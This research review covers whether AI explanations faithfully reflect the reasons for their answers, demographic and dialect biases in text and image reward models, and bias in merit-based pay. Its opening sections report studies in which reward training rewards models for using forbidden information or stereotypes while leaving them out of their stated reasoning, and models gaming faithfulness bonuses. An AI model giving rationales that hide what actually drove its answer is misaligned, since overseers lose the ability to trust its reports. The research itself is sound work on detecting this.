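Training can also make explanations worse. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied models that explain their answers step by step, with a reward model scoring the whole response. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, which don't show whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

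Their first task used multiple-choice algebra problems. Each prompt gave the solution in a "math book" and instructed the model not to use it. In the second task, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession, such as toolmaker, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes. In both tasks, the researchers knew which information the model was supposed to ignore, so they could measure that information's influence by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem or changing "toolmaker" to "person".

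To test a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, researchers had another language model write three responses to each of 200 algebra problems: a wrong answer, a right answer that didn't mention the solutions, and a right answer that admitted using them. When the prompt banned using the solutions, the reward model gave lower scores to right answers that admitted using them. It still tended to score these above wrong answers, but it scored right answers with no admission highest. A model trained on such scores is therefore rewarded for using the solution and leaving it out of the explanation.

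Selecting responses by score was enough to produce this problem. When the reward model chose the best of 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in algebra rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy also rose without the solutions, and the gap between the two conditions narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the gain doesn't mean that the chosen responses relied more on the solutions. The pronoun results are clearer, because the gap in stereotyped answers between the original and neutral sentences grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while the share of explanations that acknowledged a stereotype rose by only 7 points.

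### Giving the reward model causal evidence

Ferreira and colleagues addressed the problem by telling the reward model when the forbidden information had made a difference. They compared each response with one Llama had written without the information. If the answers differed, they added a disclaimer to the original response before scoring it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." Under a stricter rule, they added the disclaimer only if the original answer was the one the forbidden information favoured (the correct option or the stereotyped pronoun) and the answer written without it was not.

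They then trained Llama with direct preference optimization, using the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses to each prompt. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the favoured answer without mentioning the forbidden information, but gave a different answer when that information was missing.

| Reward model | What it saw | Unfaithful, algebra | Unfaithful, pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
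| None (before training) | – | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Skywork 8B | Text only | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Skywork 8B | Disclaimer after any change | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| Skywork 8B | Disclaimer under the stricter rule | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| Skywork 27B | Text only | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Skywork 27B | Disclaimer after any change | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Skywork 27B | Disclaimer under the stricter rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, and the trained model always chose its most probable next word. Ordinary training clearly raised the rate in only one of the four comparisons, from 13.7% to 20.8% on pronouns with the larger reward model. When the researchers instead took the majority answer from 16 samples, the rate on algebra also rose, from 27.2% to about 34% with either reward model. Preference training can therefore make explanations less faithful, but the effect depends on the reward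 model and the task.

The disclaimers roughly halved the unfaithful share on pronouns with the larger reward model and reduced it much less on algebra. One likely reason is that a right answer with an admission still tends to score higher than a wrong one, so the disclaimer rarely changes which response wins. In a control, the researchers added the disclaimer to every response and picked the best of 16. This was largely ineffective, which suggests that the benefit depended on the causal information.

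This method doesn't specifically reward honesty. A response gets the disclaimer whether or not its explanation already admits using the forbidden information, so the model does best if it stops using that information. Consistent with this, the disclaimers brought the model's pronoun choices 7 to 8 points closer to those it made without the profession. Acknowledgements usually became more common too, but part of the gain in faithfulness came from the model changing its decision to fit its explanation. That could be the better outcome for a judge, because a developer would rather have one that uses accuracy, as its rationale claims, than one that admits to judging by length.

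Some disclaimers must also have been wrong, because the researchers built the training data by comparing single sampled responses, which can differ by chance. If a model solved a problem 75% of the time with or without the solution, it would be right with the solution and wrong without it in 0.75 × 0.25 = 19% of comparisons, which would look like use of the solution. The researchers could measure how often this happens by changing an irrelevant part of the math book instead.

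The language model used to detect acknowledgements was also less reliable for pronouns, agreeing with human labels 79% of the time, compared with 95% for algebra. It tended to find acknowledgements that weren't there, which would make the rate of unfaithful explanations look too low.

Training a judge to match reference reasons creates the same incentive, because it rewards the text of the rationale. A possible fix, based on Ferreira and colleagues' method, is to change a property the rationale doesn't mention, such as length, check whether the verdict changes, and include the result in the reward.

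### Rewarding a model for depending on its reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried to reward faithfulness without naming a forbidden criterion. Their model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. It wrote out its reasoning first. The reward was

r = 1 + 0.3 × dep for a correct decision, and 0 for a wrong one

where dep is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the decision after a shortened version, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision that depended on the rest of the reasoning therefore earned 1.3 instead of 1.

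Cutting off the reasoning does more than remove its content. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at almost every opportunity, including 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. An interruption might therefore make the model speak more often, whatever the missing text contained.

Mendi and Bent controlled for this by replacing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Compared with the full reasoning, cutting it in half changed 27.7% of decisions, which on its own looks like strong evidence that the model used what it wrote. But filler changed 40.3%. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is their estimate of how much the content of the remaining half helped to preserve the original decision. (The paper describes the filler in one place as replacing only the removed half and in another as replacing all the reasoning. The estimate makes sense only under the second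 description.)

They trained the model three times with the faithfulness bonus and three times with a reward for accuracy alone, then measured the same difference:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy and faithfulness | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

All six figures are below the untrained model's 12.6. The runs with the bonus have a higher average, but the gap of 5.6 points is about as large as its standard error, and the three accuracy-only runs span 18 points. A study with one run of each kind could have found that the bonus helped by 18 points or hurt by 5. Each run's result was statistically significant when the researchers compared decisions within it, so a significance test on one run would not have revealed how much results vary between runs. Decision quality didn't measurably improve either.

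Mendi and Bent think the bonus failed because it used the uncontrolled comparison. A model could earn it by becoming more sensitive to interruptions, without relying more on the content of its reasoning. Another drawback is that the formula rewards reasoning that settles the question in its first half less than reasoning that leaves the decisive point until the end. Only correct decisions earn a reward and there are only two options, so the model gets the bonus only if the shortened reasoning leads to the wrong decision.

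The stated reasons improved anyway. They named the right kind of contribution, such as correcting a fact or defining a term, 37.8% of the time before training, 42.5% after training for accuracy and 47.4% with the bonus. These figures are rough because two human annotators agreed on the category only 38% of the time.

### Other rewards for faithful explanations

Although this bonus failed, a better one might work. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that helps a second model predict how the first will answer when the input changes. Making the reasoning harder to interrupt would not earn this reward by itself, because the reasoning has to contain usable information about the model's behaviour. The method did better than prompting alone. But the improvement on cues that push a model towards an answer didn't extend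 to cues that push it away from one, so the training apparently didn't teach a general habit of disclosure.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more direct reward for explanations that mention a factor when changing it changes the decision, and leave it out when it doesn't. This would penalise false mentions as well as omissions. Researchers would have to choose the factors, however, so a model could learn to report those and omit others.

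Rewarding both faithfulness and correctness can create new shortcuts. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, and gave credit only when the answer was right and the written reasoning supported it. Some prompts included a correct caption or a correct line of reasoning. The models could easily meet both conditions by following these, and they came to rely on that strategy instead of learning to recognise bad reasoning.

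### Why installed criteria may be easier to report

The random-weight experiments show that a language model can report, with moderate accuracy, criteria it has learned only from examples, so a judge's rationale could in principle be accurate. But for several reasons, such reports will probably be less accurate when the criteria are learned from ordinary preference data.

Macbeth's choices follow one fixed rule, and the prompts name all five attributes, whereas preference data mix many annotators' unrecorded reasons. A reward model may use a mixture of length, structure and confident wording that has no everyday name, so even a judge with full access to that criterion might report it as "thoroughness".

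The training may also link an installed criterion directly to its description. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to respond to prompts with randomly assigned words, then asked it what the first or second word of its response would be. The model learned to answer correctly without training on such questions. The paper explains that the model had linked each prompt with its word, and that the same link supplied the answer to the question. Macbeth's name and the word "condo" could work similarly, since they appear in both the training choices and the request for a report. A judge asked to explain a verdict on a new answer has no such reminder of the examples that shaped its criteria.

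Random weights also leave the model with little incentive to give one report over another. A dislike of high ceilings, for example, would not reflect badly on Macbeth. A judge, by contrast, was trained on much text in which good evaluators cite accuracy and clarity, and it may have been rewarded for citing them too. Ferreira and colleagues' results show how such a reward can favour an acceptable explanation over the true one.

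The native preferences in Plunkett and colleagues' third experiment, which the models had learned from ordinary training, are some evidence against too much pessimism. Before any practice at reporting, the correlations for these preferences were only 0.08 to 0.10 lower than for the installed weights. But the real difference may be larger, because common sense could have helped the models report the native preferences but not the random installed weights. A direct comparison would train two copies of the same judge to favour longer answers, one on pairs that differ only in length and the other on ordinary preference pairs in which longer answers tend to be better. If rewriting answers to change their length affected both judges' verdicts equally, any difference in how often the judges reported favouring length would come from how they had learned to favour it.

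## Merit rewards in human organisations

Many companies give each employee a performance rating and promise that raises will depend on it. Researchers can test whether raises follow from the ratings, much as they test whether a judge's verdict follows from its own criterion scores. They can also test whether some groups get larger raises than others with the same ratings.

### Equal ratings and unequal raises

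Suppose employees A and B have the same job, the same salary of $40,000 and the same rating of 4 out of 5. A gets a raise of 3%, or $1,200, and B gets 2.6%, or $1,040. One such pair proves little, because raises vary for many reasons. But if people in B's group get less on average than equally rated people in A's group, there is a conditional disparity, meaning a difference in reward that remains when measured merit is equal. At a given level of merit m, its size is

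D(m) = average reward in A's group at m − average reward in B's group at m

which is $160 in this example.

The measure of merit may itself be biased. Suppose A and B both do work that deserves a 4, but their supervisor gives B a 3. The company pays 3% for a 4 and 2% for a 3, whoever the employee is. B gets $400 less than A for equal work, yet D is zero at every rating, because the bias is in the rating, which the comparison takes as given. For this reason, Kordsmeyer et al. (2026), in *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions*, argue that researchers need to follow bias through the whole process, from ratings to promotions.

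Controlling for ratings can also make pay look less fair than it is. On a coarse five-level scale, two people rated 4 may have done work of different quality, and a manager who knows this may pay them differently. A pay disparity that remains after controlling for ratings shows that something other than the rating is related to pay, but not what it is.

### Pay records at one company

In *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers*, Castilla (2008) studied the 1996 to 2003 records of 8,898 support staff at a large American service company he calls ServiCo. The company had deliberately separated the job of rating employees from the job of setting their pay. A supervisor rated each employee from 1 to 5 and discussed the result with them. Someone more senior, usually the unit head, then used the rating to recommend a raise or bonus, and the human resources department approved it.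 The company's manual called performance the "primary basis for all employee salary increases".

To test this claim, Castilla predicted each year's salary from the previous year's salary and the employee's rating, gender, race and nationality. He controlled for education, age, length of service, part-time work, job title, unit and supervisor, and corrected for the chance that an employee would leave. If the ratings fully explained the raises, gender, race and nationality would have made no difference.

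| Comparison | Difference in next year's salary |
|---|---|
| Rating of 5 instead of 3 | +1.8% |
| Rating of 4 instead of 3 | +1.0% |
| Women compared with men | −0.4% |
| African-American compared with white employees | −0.5% |
| Hispanic compared with white employees | −0.5% |
| Asian American compared with white employees | −0.1% (not significant) |
| Born outside the US compared with US-born | −0.6% |

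Ratings affected rewards, so the stated criterion was actually used. But the gap for women was 40% as large as the benefit of getting a 4 instead of a 3. Adding ratings to the model barely changed the group differences, as expected, since the distribution of ratings looked the same for every group.

Castilla also reports that African-American employees gained less from good ratings. He estimates that the benefit of a rating of 5 was 2 percentage points lower for them, which cancelled it completely. This result is less certain than the average gaps, because adding the full set of interactions between race and rating didn't significantly improve the model (p = 0.078).

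The records don't show who caused the gaps. Human resources staff told Castilla that they didn't reject recommendations or change the amounts, which would mean the gaps came from the unit heads. However, he had no data on individual recommendations.

He also considers two reasons why equal ratings might not mean equal work. Supervisors who expect others to check their ratings for bias might even them out between groups, and managers who know this might then discount some of them. Alternatively, white men might do better work than their ratings suggest. Castilla cites laboratory experiments to reject the second explanation, but experiments elsewhere can't establish how accurate ServiCo's supervisors were. In 2003, about 72% of ratings were a 4 or a 5, so the work of employees with the same rating could differ considerably, in favour of either group.

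### How small gaps add up

To show what these gaps mean over a career, Castilla imagines a man and a woman who both start at $10 an hour. He gets a 10% raise every year and she gets 9.96%. After ten years he earns $25.94 an hour and she earns $25.84, a gap of 0.4%.

This example understates the pay gap that the regression implies. It takes 0.4% off the raise, but the estimate applies to the whole salary, so the woman's raise would be about 9.6%. If this happened every year, and existing pay differences shrank by about 2% a year as estimated in the regression, she would earn about $25.01 after ten years, a gap of 3.6%. Both calculations are hypothetical, since the average employee had been at ServiCo for only 2.65 years.

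The effect of bias in promotions can compound because each round selects from the people promoted in the last one. Suppose a company has equal numbers of men and women, and bias puts women's average rating 0.2 standard deviations below men's. If the company promotes the top 10%, women get 41% of the promotions. Over two more rounds with the same rating gap and promotion rate, their share falls to about 33% and then 26%.

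A highly cited simulation by Martell and others made this argument for a company with several levels. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, reran it and found that men's large cumulative advantage depends on several assumptions:

- The company has decades of typical promotion cycles.
- The gap between men's and women's average ratings stays constant, and ratings are equally spread out in both groups.
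- Employees leave at random, at a low and constant rate.

When Meldgin and colleagues varied these conditions, bias accumulated less if more people left, or if leaving was more closely linked to performance. Both conditions seem to have held at ServiCo, where careers were short. Employees rated 1 were about 13 times as likely to leave as those rated 3, and employees rated 2 were about 3 times as likely. We can therefore infer little about a company like ServiCo from the simulation's original result.

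Meldgin and colleagues also found that a difference in the spread of ratings can often matter more than a difference in the averages. In the example above, if men and women had the same average rating but men's ratings were 10% more spread out, women would make up 45% of the top tenth. The researchers suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might increase women's representation at the top more than reducing bias in ratings would. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a simulation can't show that it holds in a real company.

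Castilla found no significant gender gap in promotions at ServiCo, but his data included only 262 promotions. He estimated that women's promotion rate was 20% lower than men's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% lower to 7% higher, so a substantial gap is still possible.

### Experiments on meritocratic values

Personnel records can't show how the same employee would have fared as a different gender, or in a company that put less emphasis on merit. In *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, Castilla and Benard (2010) varied the employee's gender and the company's emphasis on merit in three experiments with 445 participants from business schools. The paper describes all the participants as having managerial experience, although about a fifth of those in the first experiment had never worked as managers.

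Each participant played a manager and divided a bonus pool of up to $1,000 among three employees. Two of them, Michael and Patricia, both had a rating of 4 and similar written comments, which the researchers swapped between them for half of the participants. The third employee had a 3. Before seeing these profiles, participants read five company values and marked whether they agreed with each. The values stressed fairness and pay for performance in one condition, and regular evaluation and the manager's discretion in the comparison condition of the first two experiments.

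| Experiment | Company values | Michael's bonus | Patricia's bonus | Michael's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (229 people) | Merit | $418.75 | $372.37 | $46 |
| 1 | Discretion | $368.16 | $419.69 | −$52 |
| 2 (115 people) | Merit | $412.30 | $378.37 | $34 |
| 2 | Discretion | $363.60 | $410.50 | −$47 |
| 3 (101 people) | Merit | $420.10 | $374.02 | $46 |
| 3 | Neutral | $399.66 | $401.66 | −$2 |

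Participants who read the merit values favoured Michael every time. Castilla and Benard call this the paradox of meritocracy, meaning that emphasising merit can make rewards less meritocratic.

However, more than half of the contrast in the first two experiments came from the discretion condition, in which participants favoured Patricia. Castilla and Benard suspected that mentioning discretion had made people expect bias against women and try to correct for it. In the third experiment, they replaced the statements about discretion with neutral ones about how evaluations work, and the preference for Patricia disappeared.

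This makes the third experiment the cleanest test of whether merit values increase bias, but its result is inconclusive. Michael's lead was $48 larger with the merit values than with the neutral ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.161). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about −$19 to $115. Castilla and Benard find this unsurprising because there was no gender gap in the neutral condition. But the paradox is a claim about the difference between the conditions, so finding a significant gap in only one of them isn't enough to establish it. With only 101 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

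The pattern was weaker for other decisions. In the first experiment, the standardised effect of the merit values on the gender gap was 0.28 for bonuses and 0.08 for promotion ratings, and the effect on promotion ratings wasn't significant. Castilla and Benard had expected a weaker effect on promotions because others can notice a biased promotion more easily than a slightly smaller bonus. But the two measures also worked differently. The bonuses came from a limited pool, so moving $23 from Patricia to Michael created a $46 gap, whereas participants could raise one employee's promotion rating without lowering the other's.

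Castilla and Benard propose two mechanisms. People who have just endorsed fairness may feel they have proved they aren't prejudiced, and so watch themselves less closely. They may also feel more objective, which makes them more likely to trust their own beliefs, including stereotypes. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Castilla and Benard also acknowledge that they studied only gender, gave all the employees the same job and supervisor, and presented merit only through a list of values. They expect the effect to be weaker in companies where managers have less discretion and more accountability.

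### Choosing the criteria after the candidate

A decision-maker can also make a biased choice look fair by adjusting the criteria to fit it. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to consider a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the man had, rather than crediting men and women with different strengths. When they committed to the hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

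The resulting explanation would be hard to fault on its own, because the applicant would meet a relevant criterion and the verdict would follow from it. Only a comparison with other applicants would show that the criterion changed to suit the man. Committing to criteria in advance works much like making a language-model judge write its notes before it scores anything.

Uhlmann and Cohen ran three experiments in which people made hypothetical decisions about jobs with strong gender stereotypes, so the results may not apply to ordinary hiring. The direction of bias can also differ between hiring experiments. Another well-known study found a bias against hiring women in science, but *REVERSAL* describes a registered replication in which three much larger experiments with nearly identical methods all found a bias against men. This is a good reason to want a large replication of Uhlmann and Cohen's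 work too, though it doesn't refute their findings.

Vague criteria leave more room for this kind of adjustment, and "merit" is often vague. MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Castilla about his 2025 book on meritocracy, describes his research with Aruna Ranganathan on how managers understand the word. Ideas of merit varied widely even within one organisation, and managers often applied it in ways that reflected their own experience as employees. Two managers could therefore truthfully say they reward merit while rewarding different things.

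Asking people what influenced their choices may not reveal what did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing their own thinking.

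Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that this went too far, and that the useful question was when people can report their reasons accurately. A shopper who looked at the stockings from left to right might really have thought that the last pair felt softest. Her report would then be accurate but incomplete, because it would omit why the last pair had an advantage. The same dispute arises when a language model's written reasoning omits a hint that changed its answer. Interviews can also reveal only so much about ServiCo, since unit heads could sincerely believe they had considered only performance.

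### What transparency and accountability changed

The pay gaps at ServiCo are fairly well supported. The data cover thousands of employees, and Castilla found similar results when he varied the model and analysed divisions and occupational groups separately. Castilla and Benard cite some evidence of gaps elsewhere, from a study by Elvira and Graham of a financial corporation where performance-based bonuses differed by 25% between men and women in the same jobs. The claim that emphasising merit causes bias has much less support, since it rests mainly on the three experiments from 2010, and no direct replication of them seems to have been published.

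Field studies mostly can't show whether merit systems widen or narrow demographic gaps. Castilla and Ranganathan's *The Production of Merit* cites several in which demographic inequality persisted under merit-based practices, but this doesn't show whether inequality was larger or smaller before they were adopted. ServiCo's records can't show this either, because they begin two years after the company introduced its rating system.

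Todorova's *The Paradox of Meritocracy* summarises a study of firms that rely heavily on ranking and rewarding measured performance. These firms attracted more women to junior jobs, but the share of women then fell more steeply at higher levels than in other firms. This was mainly because women were less likely to be promoted to senior roles or hired into them from outside, rather than because they left.

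Todorova suggests that these systems reward long hours, constant availability and self-promotion. If so, a firm could show no conditional disparity, giving men and women with equal ratings the same rewards, while its ratings favoured people with fewer responsibilities at home. Firms that adopt such systems may also differ from other firms in ways that affect women's careers.

The evidence on transparency and accountability is more encouraging, though limited. Castilla argues that ServiCo's gaps appeared in the size of raises because colleagues couldn't see the amounts and managers didn't have to justify them. The decision to give a raise at all was more visible, and women got raises as often as men. Across 9,191 raises and bonuses, their estimated rate was 3% higher than men's, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 9% higher. But employees born outside the US were 14.5% less likely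 to get a raise, a gap that visibility can't explain.

Castilla's *Accounting for the Gap* (2015) compared rewards at a large company before and after it made pay decisions more transparent and managers more accountable for them. The reward gaps between employees with equal ratings shrank. Because the company introduced both changes together and had no randomly assigned comparison group, the study can't show which change helped, or how much the gaps would have narrowed anyway.

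In the interview with MIT News, Castilla recommends explicit criteria and procedures, and at least one person responsible for monitoring the outcomes. Monitoring matters because nobody could detect a gap of 0.4% by reading the reasons for a single raise. Castilla cites an experiment by Crosby and others in which people perceived less discrimination when they saw the evidence in small pieces than when they saw it all together.

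## Differences between social groups in reward-model scores

With ServiCo's records, researchers could only compare different people who had the same rating, and their work may still have differed. With a reward model, researchers can score the same answer twice, changing only what the prompt says about the person asking.

### One answer, two prompts

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model. The researchers built pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). They used the 1,737 pairs in which a language model judged that the difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored each answer under both versions of the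 prompt. The researchers left out answers containing words such as "she" or "black" that would need changing to fit the other prompt.

| Pair | Average lead of the white or male prompt | Comparisons in which it scores higher | Lead for answers written for that prompt | Lead for answers written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.243 | 69.0% | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 0.236 | 73.8% | 0.379 | 0.088 |

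The answers are identical, so this is a conditional disparity in which merit is exactly equal. Even so, the averages of 0.243 and 0.236 may not affect training.

### Why the average can cancel out

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for that prompt therefore doesn't change how well a reward model fits the preference data. As a result, scores from different prompts may not be comparable, even when the prompts differ by one word.

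Some training methods cancel the constant too. Demir and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt and converts each score to

(score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every answer to the white prompt gets an extra 0.243 points, the group mean also rises by 0.243 and the converted scores don't change. The extra points would matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example by keeping only the training examples that score above 5.

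A preference among the answers themselves doesn't cancel. Answers written for the white prompt gain 0.331 points when the reward model scores them under that prompt instead of the black one, while answers written for the black prompt gain only 0.153. Demir and colleagues take the average of these two numbers as the constant and half their difference as an own-prompt bonus, which an answer receives under the prompt it was written for:

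race: (0.331 − 0.153) / 2 = 0.09

gender: (0.379 − 0.088) / 2 = 0.15

This example uses made-up scores and the published race shifts to show the difference. Answer W was written for the white prompt and answer B for the black one.

| Prompt used for scoring | Answer W | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.331 | 1.242 | W, by 0.089 |
| Black | 1.000 | 1.089 | B, by 0.089 |

Both answers score higher under the white prompt, but this doesn't help either one beat the other. Training is affected because W scores higher than B under the white prompt and B scores higher than W under the black one, so a model trained on these scores gets a higher reward by giving the two users different answers to the same request. The incentive is slight, since by the Bradley-Terry formula a lead of 0.089 corresponds to a preference of 52%, and the gender bonus to 54%.

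This test excluded answers that mention the user's race or gender, and the bonus could be larger for those. The shifts also vary a lot between answers. When direction is ignored, the race shift averages 0.508 points, about twice the net figure, so many answers scored clearly higher under the black prompt. This variation affects GRPO only if it occurs among answers to the same prompt, and the published averages don't show how much of it does.

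### What training did with the bonus

Demir and colleagues then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on conversations that don't refer to people, and trained it with GRPO using the Skywork model as the reward model. They compared answers under a single prompt to avoid prompt constants. Under the female prompt, for example, they scored the answers written for that prompt and the answers written for the male prompt, after changing words such as "he" to "she" in the second set. The two sets had nearly the same distribution of scores before GRPO training. After training, the distributions had moved apart, and the answers written for the group in the prompt scored higher.

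The model trained with ordinary GRPO also did worse on two outside tests than those trained with four modified versions. It had the largest gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Three language-model judges rated its answers least consistent between groups in advice, tone and assumptions about ability. The judges agreed only modestly after correcting for chance, though averaging over many answers makes the comparison more reliable. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the trained model looked no more biased than before.

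The printed examples illustrate such differences, although they come from a model trained with one of the modifications. When two users asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, the model advised the white user to diversify their income and consult a financial adviser, and referred the Black user to Black-led financial institutions, nonprofits and churches.

One modification helps to test whether the own-prompt bonus caused the separation. It scores each answer under both prompts, swapping gender or race words where necessary, and averages the two scores. An answer and its swapped version then get the same reward, so treating the groups differently doesn't increase the model's reward. With this modification, the separation in scores was among the smallest of all the methods, which suggests that the bonus caused much of it. But the gap in yes-or-no decisions grew under every modification,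 so the bonus probably wasn't the only cause. The test measures this gap in log odds, so part of the growth may reflect training making the model more confident in all its decisions, rather than a change in how it treats the groups.

### When the answer states the writer's identity

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) found preferences in the opposite direction using a different test. The test compared two copies of the same answer, one with "I am a woman." added to the start and the other with "I am a man." Both copies answered the same prompt, so a prompt constant can't explain a preference between them.

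Kumar and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B on answers from a legal-advice forum. They then compared its scores for copies of the same answer that differed only in an opening sentence. The model preferred the copy that began "I am a woman." to the one that began "I am a man." in 90% of comparisons, and "I am black." to "I am white." in 79%. Tiny score differences could produce these percentages, so the researchers also added the sentences to answers of different quality. When the better answer began "I am a man." and the worse one "I am a woman.", the model's accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points from its usual 79%. When the better answer began "I am white." and the worse one "I am black.", it fell by 10.2 points.

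These results don't contradict those from the prompt swaps, because the added sentence describes the person giving advice, not the person asking for it, and the model and its training data were different. But the results do show that one test isn't enough to establish which group reward models favour in general.

### Dialect

The way people write to a chatbot may indicate their race, even though they seldom state it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and on what it calls White Mainstream English (WME). The test started with 1,843 prompts from the test set RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Software then converted the texts to AAL using ten grammatical rules and ten rules that respell words to match pronunciation. For example,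 "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models picked the preferred answer less often in the AAL version, by an average of 4 percentage points. The fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. The software converted both answers, so a fixed penalty for AAL would largely cancel out. The fall therefore means that the models were worse at telling good answers from bad ones in AAL. In the iPhone example, one model correctly favoured a refusal in WME, but in AAL it favoured an answer that gave out the PIN.

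The researchers also compared the scores of the WME and AAL versions of the same text. They repeated this with 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAL tweets that people had rewritten in WME. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the model preferred WME.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy with AAL (points) | WME preference, software-made pairs | WME preference, human-written pairs |
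|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | −7 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | −2 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | −2 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 |

On the software-made pairs, every model preferred WME, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. On the human-written pairs, six models significantly preferred WME, nine preferred AAL and two had no clear preference.

This disagreement raises doubts about whether the pairs hold quality fixed. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated the respelling software on social-media posts, giving it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. In one converted answer, the assistant asks the user to "uploat" their blood-test results. A reward model might penalise this as a typing error without penalising AAL itself.

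An embedding model can check whether two texts have similar meanings, but it can't settle this question. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found an average similarity of 0.92 between the tweets that make up most of the human-written set and their WME versions, compared with about 0.41 for unrelated texts. But WME texts with randomly inserted or swapped letters were even closer to the originals, at about 0.95, so two texts can pass this check even when one is full of typos.

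The human-written pairs have a different weakness. Their AAL texts are the originals and their WME texts are rewrites, while the software-made pairs were rewritten in the other direction. A reward model that preferred originals to rewrites would therefore favour AAL in the human-written pairs and WME in the software-made ones, which is roughly what many of the models did. The double rewrites that Reber and colleagues used for typos could help with this problem. Researchers would convert a text to AAL and back again, then compare the two converted versions. The human-written texts also had no prompts, so the models scored them in an unfamiliar format.

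Elle's own tests of reward models also found no consistent bias for or against AAL. The models scored isolated words found only in the AAL texts higher than those found only in the mainstream texts, but in full reasoning problems the penalties for dialect varied with the task and the model.

Mire and colleagues' clearest result is that, when the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models gave higher scores to WME replies than to AAL versions of the same replies, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Both versions answered the same prompt, so the prompt's own effect on the score cancels out, but the unnatural spelling may still account for part of the difference. Training on these scores would push a chatbot to answer AAL speakers in WME. Some speakers may want that, as Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable and trustworthy than one that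 used standard English.

### Image reward models

Developers of image generators use reward models to measure image quality, including how well a picture matches its prompt and how much people like it. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of optimizing images for these scores. They used generators that turn random noise into an image. They kept the generator and the prompt fixed and adjusted only the noise, in small steps that increased the score.

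In one study, researchers gave an image generator starting noise that produced people of different races from prompts that didn't mention race, such as "photo of a doctor". After they raised the images' scores from the reward model HPS, a classifier labelled the people as White in 89% of the images that had originally shown non-White people. The figure was 76% for another reward model, ImageReward, and 36% for CLIP. Images of White people almost always stayed White.

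More of the images stayed non-White when the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the reward instead of raising it. The change therefore depended at least partly on the reward, even if adjusting the noise in any direction might make a generator produce its most typical image of a doctor. The exact percentages are less certain because the classifier used CLIP's image features and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so the adjustments may have changed those features more than they changed what a person would see.

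Raising the score from PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, made pictures more sexual, although the prompts asked for ordinary scenes such as a person holding a book. The share that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work rose by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 percentage points for pictures of men.

Abdel Magid and colleagues compared reward-model scores for sets of matched images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. The researchers acknowledge that the matched images also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background. If the software that made the images rendered White faces more cleanly, a neutral measure of image quality could produce the same ranking.

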